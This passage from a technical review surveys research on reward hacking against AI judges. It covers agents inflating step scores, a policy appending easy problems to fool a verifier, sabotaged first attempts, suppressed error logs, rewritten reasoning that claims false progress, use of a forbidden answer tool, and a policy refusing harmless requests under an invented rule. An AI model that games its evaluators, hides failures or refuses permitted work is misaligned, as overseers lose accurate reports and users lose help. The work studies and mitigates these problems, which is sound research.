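where $A_i^{\text{out}}$ measures how much better the run's outcome was than that of other runs on the same task. The judge's score for the turn is $r_{i,t}$, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores that those runs received at turn $t$. (The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5. Each turn gets only its own step score, so a longer run doesn't automatically earn more.

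The runs still became longer. After update 30 of 50, the step scores kept rising while the outcome scores fell. By the end, the agent made more than three times as many tool calls as one trained on outcomes alone, and 44.1 per cent of its runs hit a limit before it finished.

| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per run | Runs that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
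| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and step scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and step scores, decaying weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

In the shot-choosing task, the agent with the fixed weight scored 0.482. It could have scored 0.478 by selecting every candidate shot.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge encouraged the agent to look at more frames, reason for longer and check its own work. These habits helped at first but later used up the time the agent needed to finish. The credit formula suggests that the outcome score didn't correct this because an unfinished edit lowers the credit of every turn in the run by the same amount, whether or not the turn was a redundant inspection. The judge's score, however, can favour each redundant inspection individually.

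The remedy was to keep $\lambda$ at 0.5 until update 20, reduce it to zero by update 30, and then train on outcomes alone. This produced the best overall score, with most of the gain on Fine Cut. The other three tasks scored about the same as with outcomes alone. Fine Cut runs contained a more even mix of good and bad turns, which an outcome score does not distinguish. This may explain why step scores were more useful there.

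Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, so a developer with a different task might need a failed run of their own to choose the timing. Zhao and colleagues also evaluated each final model four times, which averages out random variation in the evaluation but not in the training.

They define the agent's state to include the text of earlier turns, images, tool outputs and the edit in progress, so missing history is not the obvious explanation for the redundant tool calls.

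### A second problem after the answer

A judge that receives a complete solution can detect where it ends, so "Thank you." should not pass. But the learner can still change what the judge treats as the solution.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a judge that reads a mathematics problem and a whole solution, comments on each step, marks it correct or incorrect, and gives a final yes-or-no verdict. To train the judge without known answers, they had another model check every solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. The policy, again based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, received a reward of 1 when the judge's final verdict was yes and 0 when it was no.

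Within 50 to 100 training steps, the average reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. The policy had learned to attempt the given problem and then append a different, easy problem with a correct solution. In one case, it had to find how many minutes a walk took, including a stop at a coffee shop. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then added an unrelated calculation, multiplying a small matrix by $-\tfrac12$. The judge gave the response the full reward of 1.0.

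The earlier fixed-item test changed the steps before a fixed step, whereas here the policy changes what follows a fixed wrong solution. The intended score for the walking problem is 0 with or without the matrix, but the appended exercise raised the actual score to 1.

Checking every step didn't protect the judge. A version of the judge that gave only a final verdict lasted longer, until about training step 400, before it collapsed in the same way. The policy could also see all the text that the judge saw, since it had the problem in its context and had written the rest itself.

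Rahman and colleagues stopped the appending with three format checks. A response could earn a reward only if it had exactly one answer section, exactly one boxed result and nothing after the answer. With these checks, the policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks reached 47.4 per cent, up from 34.5 per cent before reinforcement learning. The same model trained with known answers reached 43.9 per cent. The advantage over known answers remained when accuracy was averaged over 16 attempts per problem, at about 45 against 41 per cent. In a separate control, rewards from a coin toss produced no improvement.

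The checks treat the symptom but don't make the judge better at identifying which problem a solution addresses. A response that solved only the matrix exercise would satisfy all three rules. The accuracies suggest that the policy didn't learn to do this, perhaps because the judge detects a substitution more easily when the response doesn't attempt the real problem.

### More steps or fewer

The reward in that experiment used only the judge's final verdict. When Rahman and colleagues also tried using the judge's marks for individual steps, the policy changed how it divided its work into steps.

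One version combined the share of steps marked correct with the verdict $y$, which is 1 or 0:

$$r=0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later on, with separate steps for stating that a number was in base $b$, writing it out and simplifying the result.

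Splitting correct steps into smaller ones raises the reward only if another step is counted as wrong. If one of five steps is wrong, the share of correct steps is 0.8. Splitting the four correct steps into 20 raises the share to $20/21$, or about 0.95, which increases the reward by 0.06. If every step is correct, the share is 1 however many steps there are. This reward therefore encourages splitting most when the solution has a flaw, or when the judge is likely to find one.

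A second version, Selective Advantage, reinforced steps marked correct in successful solutions and penalised steps marked incorrect in failed ones. It ignored all other steps. Solutions grew longer with this version too. The judge struggled with long solutions and marked few of their steps as incorrect, so long failed solutions received hardly any penalty.

A third version caused the opposite problem. It gave each correct step a reward of $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of steps in the solution, and compared that reward with the average over all steps of all solutions to the problem. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one step.

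For example, suppose there are two correct solutions, one with a single step and one with ten, and each solution's step rewards add up to 1. The single step gets 1 and each of the ten steps gets 0.1, so the mean over all eleven steps is about 0.18. The single step is 0.82 above the mean. Each step of the longer solution is 0.08 below it, and since the first step also gets credit for the nine after it, its total is −0.82. Training therefore makes the longer solution less likely, even though it is also correct.

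Cheng and colleagues had almost the same problem when they subtracted the average step score of other responses from every step. A response with more steps had more subtracted in total, so the model stopped using the blank lines that separated its steps. They fixed this by averaging the baseline over the maximum response length, which is the same for every response.

For the *ScalePRM* rewards, the choice was between penalising the number of steps and leaving the step marks out of the reward. Across three benchmarks, accuracy was 41.1 per cent with the final verdict alone, 41.2 with the $1/K$ reward and 44.0 with Selective Advantage, which did best. However, Selective Advantage's solutions kept growing without a penalty on the number of steps. The reward that included the share of correct steps did worst. Step marks can therefore improve accuracy, but rewarding only the final verdict gets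 most of the benefit and doesn't directly reward dividing the work into steps differently.

### Paying for improvement

Simply asking a model to correct its own mistakes can make its answers worse. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct any errors in its answers to mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved both the first and second attempts, but the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged.

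One response is to reward improvement, for example with $r_2-r_1$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the first and second attempts. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, tried this with programs, scoring each attempt by the share of tests it passed. The model often learned to write worse first programs, which left more room for improvement.

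Their own method, CoCoS, returns part of the credit for the first attempt. For two turns, the reward is

$$R=\gamma r_1+(r_2-r_1)=r_2-(1-\gamma)\,r_1.$$

(The symbol $\gamma$ is a weight on earlier attempts here, not the usual discount on future rewards.) The values below are our own calculation from this formula, for attempts that pass either all the tests or none:

| First attempt | Second attempt | $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=0.5$ | $\gamma=1$ |
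|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Cho and colleagues chose $\gamma=0.5$, which gives a model that is right both times half the reward of one that is wrong first and then right. Whenever $\gamma$ is below 1, a lower $r_1$ increases the reward for any given $r_2$. Setting $\gamma=1$ removes this incentive to do worse on the first attempt, but it also removes any direct reward for improvement, and the model in their experiments didn't learn to correct itself. At $\gamma=2$, which rewards both attempts equally, training was unstable.

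The incentive would grow with the number of attempts. Expanding their general formula for $T$ attempts gives

$$R=r_T-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{\,T-1-t}\,r_t,$$

so every attempt except the last counts against the total. With $\gamma=0.5$ and four attempts, a model that is right every time earns 0.125, and one that fails three times before succeeding earns 1. Cho and colleagues trained with only two attempts but recommend extending the method to more. (Potential-based shaping, which a later section covers, also pays for progress but without changing which policy is best.)

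The measured first attempts did not get worse at $\gamma=0.5$. On 500 test problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B's first-attempt accuracy was 45.0 per cent, up from 9.0 per cent for the starting model, and its second-attempt accuracy was 54.2 per cent. First-attempt accuracy also rose in two other small models, from 10.4 to 57.2 per cent and from 16.6 to 48.2 per cent.

The 9.0 per cent is a weak baseline because it was measured after preliminary training on another dataset and without worked examples in the prompt. The original Qwen model scored 43.8 per cent with three such examples. A better comparison is a version trained with the same reward on second attempts only, with the first attempts written in advance. It reached 46.4 per cent on first attempts, so if CoCoS held back Qwen's first programs, the effect was probably small.

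If we count each attempt as simply right or wrong, the trained Qwen model's average reward was $0.542-0.5\times0.450$, or about 0.32. If it had instead written a useless first program and then solved the problem on its second attempt as often as it normally does on its first, its average reward would have been 0.45. By this estimate, sabotaging the first attempt would have earned more reward than the policy that training found. The two would be about equal at $\gamma=0.8$, because a good first draft makes a good second one more likely. For a model that can get the second attempt right whatever the first one looks like, only $\gamma=1$ removes the incentive to sabotage the first.

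Training may have missed this strategy because small models start out copying themselves. When the original Qwen model's second program was wrong, it was almost identical to the first in 93 per cent of cases. If the two programs are the same, the formula reduces to $R=\gamma r_1$. With $\gamma=0$, copying never earns a reward, so the model has to make its two programs differ, which it can easily do by spoiling the first. With $\gamma=0.5$, a correct copy earns 0.5, which initially pushes the model to improve its first program. Longer training, or a model that revises more freely, might still find the higher-reward strategy.

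The model can see its first program when it writes the second. It isn't given the first program's score, $r_1$, but the prompt includes the tests, and the program and tests together determine $r_1$. So the exploit doesn't depend on missing history, and adding a record of the first attempt wouldn't remove the incentive.

### Separate credit for each attempt

Kumar and colleagues also rewarded improvement, with a much larger bonus, and their model's first answers did not get worse. Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and strongly penalizes the model if its first answers drift from the original model's. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of $\alpha(r_2-r_1)$ to the second answer's reward, with $\alpha=10$.

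Kumar and colleagues apply a strict penalty in the first stage to get the model to revise its answers rather than copy them. Cho and colleagues describe the penalty as a safeguard against deliberately bad first answers, but there is no bonus to exploit in that stage. In the second stage, only a much weaker penalty discourages changes to the first answers.

The better protection is the way they assign credit. Added together, the rewards in the second stage come to

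$$r_1+r_2+10\,(r_2-r_1)=11r_2-9r_1,$$

which is 11 for wrong-then-right and only 2 for right-then-right. If the first answer got credit for this total, the incentive to fail would be far stronger than in CoCoS. Instead, Kumar and colleagues credit each answer only with its own reward. The first answer gets $r_1$, so it should be right. The second gets $11r_2-10r_1$, but by then $r_1$ is settled, so the only way to earn more is to get the second answer right. CoCoS, by contrast, applies the combined reward to both attempts.

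The results are consistent with this. On mathematics problems, SCoRe reached 60.0 per cent accuracy on the first attempt and 64.4 per cent on the second. Without the bonus, it reached 60.0 and 62.6 per cent, so the bonus improved second-attempt accuracy without lowering first-attempt accuracy. On a programming benchmark of 164 problems, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7 per cent before training to 52.4 per cent after, a difference of two problems.

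This protection would weaken if the first answer also received discounted credit for the second. With an ordinary discount factor $\gamma$, the first answer's return would be

$$(1-\gamma\alpha)\,r_1+\gamma(1+\alpha)\,r_2,$$

and a lower $r_1$ would pay, for a given $r_2$, whenever $\gamma\alpha$ is greater than 1. Kumar and colleagues tested $\gamma=0.8$ with $\alpha=1$, where the weight on $r_1$ is still positive, and the model went back to leaving its answers unchanged. With $\alpha=10$ the weight would be −7, a case they don't report.

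The strict penalty may not suit small models. When Cho and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reward fell to zero. They suggest that the model's two answers were so similar that holding the first in place also held back the second. Training was stable when they removed the penalty, or when they first taught the model to change its answers. A small Llama model eventually collapsed even without the penalty.

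Separate credit works well for two attempts at the same problem because the first attempt has its own reward. It is harder to use in a long task where early steps lead to reward only later. In the coffee task, the agent gets no reward for going to the machine until it reaches the office, so an agent that credited each step only with its own reward would never learn to fetch the coffee.

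## How do learners exploit what the evaluator believes happened?

In the mathematics experiments, a judge of whole solutions could read everything the learner had written. When an agent installs software or shops online, much of its work happens outside the text it writes, and the evaluator receives only a log, some screenshots or the agent's own account. Suppose an office agent is sent to fetch coffee, and the evaluator sees only the agent's log of the errand. The evaluator has to score what probably happened, so the agent can get a higher score either by fetching the coffee or by making the log suggest that it did.

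### Scoring a belief

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this situation mathematically. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory and $G(\tau)$ its true return. The evaluator sees only $O(\tau)$, for instance a log file, and forms a belief $B(\tau'\mid O(\tau))$, which assigns a probability to each trajectory $\tau'$ that might have occurred. The score is the average true return under that belief:

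$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\sum_{\tau'}B(\tau'\mid O(\tau))\,G(\tau').$$

In this model, the evaluator values the right things and can be wrong only about the facts. The learner sees the full state at every step.

Lang and colleagues study the case where the same trajectory always produces the same observations and the evaluator compares pairs of runs by their scores. They show that a reward model fitted with the standard formula to unlimited comparisons recovers the judged return $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to an added constant. Training therefore maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the policy's runs, instead of the average true return $J(\pi)$.

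### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For each trajectory, the overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which the judged return exceeds the true one, or 0 if it doesn't. The underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which it falls short, or 0. Lang and colleagues write $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ for the averages over a policy's runs, and define two faults by comparing a policy $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

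- Deceptive inflation: $\bar E^+(\pi)>\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The evaluator overestimates the policy more, and the policy scores higher.
- Overjustification: $\bar E^-(\pi)<\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The evaluator underestimates the policy less, but the policy is worse.

They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail. The advisor ends up better informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

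Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that is optimal for the true return but not for the judged return, and let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be optimal for the judged return but not for the true one. If observations are deterministic, then by the theorem $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has at least one of the two faults relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof is short. On every trajectory $E^+-E^-=G_{\text{obs}}-G$, so for every policy

$$\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi).$$

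The policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher judged return and a lower true return than $\pi^*$, so the right side is larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. The left side can be larger only if $\bar E^+$ is higher or $\bar E^-$ is lower. The policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation if $\bar E^+$ is higher, and of overjustification if $\bar E^-$ is lower.

The argument follows almost directly from the definitions, so it holds very generally, but it doesn't predict how large the errors will be or whether training will reach the optimum. "Deceptive" doesn't imply intention here. Overestimation isn't harmful in itself, and Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the best policy looks better than it is.

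### An error missing from the log

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics-card drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator reads the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA is worth 10. A failed attempt at CUDA is worth −5, or −6 if the agent suppressed the error message. The extra penalty for suppression can take other values, but we use 1 throughout. Once the drivers are in place, the agent can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install it with error messages suppressed. A successful installation appears in the log either way.

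If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent either stopped (a total of 1) or hid a failure (a total of −5). If the evaluator assigns probability $q$ to a hidden failure, it scores such a log $1-6q$. Let $p$ be the probability that the installation succeeds. The table gives average returns for two settings.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True, $p=q=0.5$ | Judged, $p=q=0.5$ | True, $p=0.1$, $q=0.9$ | Judged, $p=0.1$, $q=0.9$ |
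|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, suppress errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, the evaluator scores a visible failure −4 and a silent log −2, so the policy gains two points by suppressing the error whenever the installation fails. Suppressing errors lowers the true return by 0.5, but the evaluator overestimates the policy's return by 1.5 on average, which makes this a case of deceptive inflation.

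In the second setting, the installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop. But the evaluator is so suspicious that a silent log scores −4.4, worse than the −4 for a visible failure. The highest-scoring policy therefore attempts the installation with full logging, which is overjustification. When Lang and colleagues trained a reward model on a simulated evaluator's choices, the resulting policy suppressed errors in the first setting and attempted the installation with full logging in the second.

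More suspicion therefore does not always solve the problem. If $q$ is above 5/6, the agent no longer gains by suppressing errors. But if the installation's chance of success is above zero and below one in three, no value of $q$ makes stopping the highest-scoring policy.

The incentive would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly about it. An evaluator who knew that the agent always attempted CUDA with errors suppressed would read a silent log as a failure, so $q$ would be 1. In the first setting, the policy would then score its true 3.0. Lang and colleagues prove that judged and true returns are equal for every policy under these conditions. A fixed reward model can't adjust this way, because it gives the same log the same score even when the policy changes.

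This exploit needs neither a history-dependent reward nor a learner that lacks information. The agent sees the full state. In the first setting, the judged return is even a sum of ordinary rewards for states: 1 for the drivers, 13 for CUDA, −2 for a visible failure and 0 for a hidden one, with 3 subtracted from every run. (That is our own calculation. Lang and colleagues note that the judged return can't always be split up in this way, since a belief may depend on the log as a whole.)

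If developers knew the evaluator's belief, they could use the comparisons to fit the true return instead of the judged return. This would determine the true return up to a constant in a second example, about overly detailed logs, but not in the CUDA example. There, a successful installation produces the same log with or without error suppression, so developers can't learn from the comparisons how the evaluator values each case. A return function that strongly favours success with errors suppressed fits the data as well as the true one.

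People also don't form beliefs over complete trajectories, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents a belief as a list of features and their strengths. In a well-known example, evaluators believed a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they approved. Even a correct model of such beliefs may not be enough to determine the true return from the feedback.

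### Changing only the written reasoning

Lang and colleagues leave out the case in which the agent tells the evaluator what it did. But many judges of web agents read such an account, because they receive the reasoning the agent wrote before each action as well as the actions and screenshots. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) measures how much this reasoning affects the verdict.

Its main experiment applies the fixed-item test to 800 whole runs on 659 web tasks, such as booking and shopping. Another language model rewrote the agent's reasoning at every step, while the actions and screenshots stayed the same. Nine vision-language models judged the original and rewritten versions. Rewriting the reasoning can't turn a failed task into a successful one, so any rise in the share of failed runs that a judge passes (the false positive rate) is an error.

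Rewrites that claimed progress the agent hadn't made raised false positive rates the most, by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. (The "up to 90%" in the paper's abstract is a relative increase.) Rewrites that changed only the style typically added 5 to 10 points. Judges with stronger visual reasoning were more robust, although a 7.5-point increase more than doubled o4-mini's low initial rate. All nine judges date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better.

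The log in the CUDA example lacked the decisive fact, but here the judge could sometimes see it. In one run, the agent clicked the wrong check-in date, and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success when the agent's reasoning was rewritten to claim falsely that it had chosen the right one. Misreading images can't fully explain the effect, because rewriting the reasoning still raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points when text captions replaced the screenshots, compared with 27.3 points with the screenshots. Since the rewriting covered every step, the experiment doesn't show whether a single false claim would be enough or whether the effect builds up over many.

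In a smaller case study, two web agents based on GPT-5 mini attempted 50 tasks and wrote the text themselves. One was told to report problems plainly, and the other to sound confident and play problems down. Their true success rates were nearly identical, but the confident agent's judged success rate exceeded its true rate by 19.6 points with GLM-4.1V as the judge and by 22.9 points with GPT-4o, or roughly ten runs. The instructions may also have changed the agents' actions, which the main experiment kept fixed.

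Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase in false positives caused by false claims of progress. The increase fell from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B. Having the judges first list the task's key requirements as a rubric helped some of them, but less consistently.

Strong warnings, or removing the reasoning altogether, also lowered the share of genuine successes that judges recognised by 10 to 20 points. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that these measures mostly make judges stricter rather than better at telling success from failure. The same problem arises with a suspicious evaluator in the CUDA example, where a high $q$ removes the reward for hiding errors but also lowers the score of an agent that rightly stopped.

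In both experiments, people caused the manipulation, either by having a model rewrite the text or by telling an agent how to write. No agent learned it from reward. The results therefore show that the judges can be manipulated, but not that agents would learn to manipulate them through training.

### Does training find such openings?

Several 2026 studies trained language models against judges and checked the results by another standard. Most scored single responses, so they show that learners can exploit judges even without a history of earlier steps.

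In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned smaller judges to imitate the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, which they used as the standard of quality. They then trained policies against the smaller judges. When these judges scored without reasoning first, the policies eventually received nearly top marks from them, while their scores from the large model fell. When the judges reasoned first, the policies' scores from the large model rose too, steeply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

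That looked like success until Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one policy, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It was refusing harmless requests, citing an invented rule against them, and adding a favourable assessment of its own refusal. These responses gave a false account of the circumstances in which the policy had answered, and they misled both the large model that served as the standard and GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. Policies built on two other base models did less well on that benchmark.

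The judges' accuracy on ready-made answers did not predict these differences. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 0.88 for agreement with the large model, slightly higher than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's 0.86.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit found by accident. In one of 16 training runs, a small Qwen model, rewarded when GPT-4o marked its answers correct, suddenly began to score much better on questions from a separate test. At the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3 per cent of its answers, but only 6.7 per cent contained the reference answer. The model had learned to use headings, bullet points and sections of supposed context. When Su had GPT-4o add similar formatting to other models' answers, their judged accuracy rose by 7 to 13 points. The exploit hasn't reappeared since Su switched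 to a judge with a much shorter prompt, but this is only modest evidence that the new judge is safer, because the exploit occurred in just one of the original runs.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from an evaluator model's answers to questions about whether a solution was correct. Accuracy improved at first but collapsed much later while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to produce wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Including known answers for 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the collapse.

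*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how an environment would respond to an agent's next action. The model learned to raise the judge's score by inserting statements that the operation had succeeded. Adding a rule-based check to the reward counteracted this. The setting involves agents, but each training example contained a single predicted turn.

Why does training find some openings and not others? In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) point out that a policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes produces it by chance and the judge then accepts it. They call the expected number of such rewarded responses per training step the exposure:

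$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat p$ is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. In 12 of their 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit the judge. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only 6.

Lyu and colleagues had included the patterns in earlier fine-tuning for most of these policies. Without that fine-tuning, the patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses. With 256 responses per step, exposure is below 0.03 even if the judge accepts every response that contains them, and no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. Exploitation also never occurred on easy problems, where honest answers already earn plenty of reward.

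*Gaming the Judge* measured how often judges accept misleading reasoning, but not how often an agent in training would produce it. Agents that reason in writing describe their progress at almost every step, so they may well overstate it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior, though the false positive rate alone can't establish that.

Evidence from whole trajectories is scarcer. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching, but also gave them a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. The reward depended only on the final result. Three models used the tool in 0.1 to 0.9 per cent of cases before training and in at least 99.7 per cent afterwards. Their success rate without it fell to zero.

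In this case, the intended standard depended on the agent's history, but the reward did not. The agents presented the result as an ordinary search in only 5 to 15 per cent of cases, which makes sense because concealment earned nothing. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that training teaches agents to exploit what an evaluator can't see, but weak evidence that it teaches them to create false beliefs. Results were mixed in the study's role-playing task, where agents could conceal their mistakes. The paper's text describes deception rising to nearly 100 per cent in every task, but in this one its figures rose from 88 to 93 per cent for one model and fell for the other two.

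Training against a judge of whole trajectories can also work well. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained computer-use agents with rewards from one of three such judges or from rule-based checks. They then used the rules to test every agent on tasks outside the training set. Averaged over two base models and three kinds of task, agents trained against the paper's own judge, which works from the screenshots and actions, succeeded on 29.8 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 26.5 per cent for agents trained on the rules. Agents trained against the other two judges succeeded on between 24 and 25 per cent. The rules can also be wrong. When people reviewed 71 other runs on which a judge and the rules disagreed, they agreed with the judge more often. These success rates don't show whether any of the agents learned to mislead its judge. That would require comparing the judge's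 verdicts with the rules' verdicts on the same runs over the course of training.

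## What happens when a fallible model keeps the record of the past?

The reward machine for the coffee task changes state when it receives the event "at the coffee machine". On a grid, a few lines of code can produce that event by comparing coordinates. A robot with a camera, or an evaluator that has only a log of the errand, needs a trained model to recognise the event, and that model will sometimes be wrong.

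Parac and colleagues calculate how often false alarms occur in OfficeWorld. Suppose the coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, on squares with a coffee machine and on squares without one. Only two of the 108 squares have a machine, so there are far more chances for a false alarm than for a true detection. When the sensor fires, the agent is at a coffee machine only about 65 per cent of the time. On a walk of 50 steps through empty corridors, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 40 per cent.

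If the reward were Markovian, a false alarm would affect the reward for only one step. In a reward machine, a false alarm changes the memory state from "no coffee yet" to "has coffee", and it stays that way until the agent reaches the office. A missed detection also persists, because the state remains "no coffee yet" unless the agent happens to visit the coffee machine again.

### Three ways to track the machine state

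*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three methods for agents that must act without knowing which events actually occurred.

The simplest method takes the recogniser's most likely answer $\hat\sigma_t$ at each step and updates the machine as if that answer were certain, so $\hat u_t=\delta_u(\hat u_{t-1},\hat\sigma_t)$. The agent's input then includes a single machine state, with no indication of how uncertain that state is.

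Independent belief updating keeps a probability $b_t(u)$ for every machine state. If $P_t(\sigma)$ is the recogniser's probability that the events $\sigma$ occurred at step $t$, the update is

$$b_t(u')=\sum_{u,\sigma}\mathbf 1[\delta_u(u,\sigma)=u']\;b_{t-1}(u)\,P_t(\sigma).$$

In direct prediction, which the paper calls temporal dependency modelling, a model reads the whole history and outputs a probability for each machine state, without the step-by-step update. In most of the experiments, the model was a recurrent network trained on histories labelled with the true machine state.

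A mining task shows why the second method can fail. A robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, which earns a reward of 1. It can't tell gold from iron pyrite, but it has an estimate for each cell of the probability that the cell contains gold. Suppose it digs in a cell with an estimate of 0.3. Its belief that it has gold is now 0.3. If it digs there again, the update treats the second dig as a fresh 30 per cent chance and raises the belief to $0.3+0.7\times0.3=0.51$. After $k$ digs the belief is

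$$b_k=1-0.7^k,$$

which is 0.83 after five digs and 0.97 after ten. The correct probability is still 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't, and every dig there has the same result. (A belief of 0.51 would be correct after one dig in each of two such cells, if their contents were independent.)

For this task, Li and colleagues implemented direct prediction by updating the belief only the first time the robot digs in a cell. That works on a small grid but is harder with camera images, where no two inputs are identical and the program would have to work out which ones share an error.

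A better recogniser does not always help. Li and colleagues prove that, given an ideal recogniser, all three methods can be exactly right if the agent can see the full state of the environment. If the agent can't see the full state, only direct prediction can be exactly right. Suppose a hidden fact is equally likely to be true or false and stays the same for the whole run, and the machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ if the fact is true. The first observation reveals nothing, so the correct belief in $u_1$ is 0.5. The second observation reveals that the fact is false, so the belief should fall to 0. But the machine has no transition out of $u_1$, so independent updating can never lower that probability.

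### What the agents learned

Li and colleagues trained agents with each method in the mining task and in three larger environments. In three of the four, the methods led to noticeably different behaviour:

| Task | Hard guesses | Independent updates | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Digs in one nearby pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | Digs in the same cells repeatedly | Digs in several different cells |
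| Traffic light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Goes in and does the chores | Wanders about outside | Goes in and does the chores |

In the mining task, one pyrite cell has an estimated 0.6 probability of gold. Hard guessing rounds this up to certainty, so the agent heads for the depot with worthless ore.

In the traffic-light task, the agent drives through an intersection to fetch a package, then drives home. If it ran a red light, it is penalised when it gets home. Its camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the intersection. The light is usually red less than half the time, so the most likely answer to whether it was red is "no", and the agent's record never shows a violation.

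The kitchen has three chores, each already done at the start with probability 1/3, and the agent must be inside to see which are done. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, explains what happens while the agent is outside. At every step, the best possible recogniser gives each chore a probability of 1/3 of being done. Updating that treats these estimates as independent raises the belief that a given chore is done to $1-(2/3)^t$ after $t$ steps, or 98 per cent after ten. If the chores are independent of each other, the belief that all three are done is then about 95 per cent, when it should be 1 in 27, or about 4 per cent.

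Hard guessing succeeds in the kitchen partly by luck. It rounds a 1/3 probability down to "not done" for every chore, which is often wrong but makes the agent go in and look. Independent updating succeeds at the traffic light because it can represent doubt about a single crossing. So which method is safer depends on the task.

In all four environments, direct prediction did about as well as an agent that received the true events. The comparison agents, which had memory but no reward machine, made little progress in any of them. In the three larger environments, Li and colleagues trained these comparison agents with recurrent PPO, which combines a standard policy-training algorithm (proximal policy optimisation) with a recurrent network that summarises the past.

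The two methods differed in what they learned from as well as in how they stored the past. In the larger environments, the direct predictor had learned from 2,000 episodes labelled with the true machine states. Recurrent PPO had to work out from rare rewards which past events mattered. The result shows that a record of the right facts helps a great deal if someone can supply correct labels to train the predictor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such labels may be scarce for rare events.

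In the fourth environment, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal. All three methods led to good policies, although only direct prediction tracked the machine state well on random runs. The recognisers were least certain when the car was at the edge of touching distance, and the trained agents could avoid that uncertainty by driving closer. An agent can therefore sometimes act in ways that make its own record more accurate.

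### Misled by a faulty input

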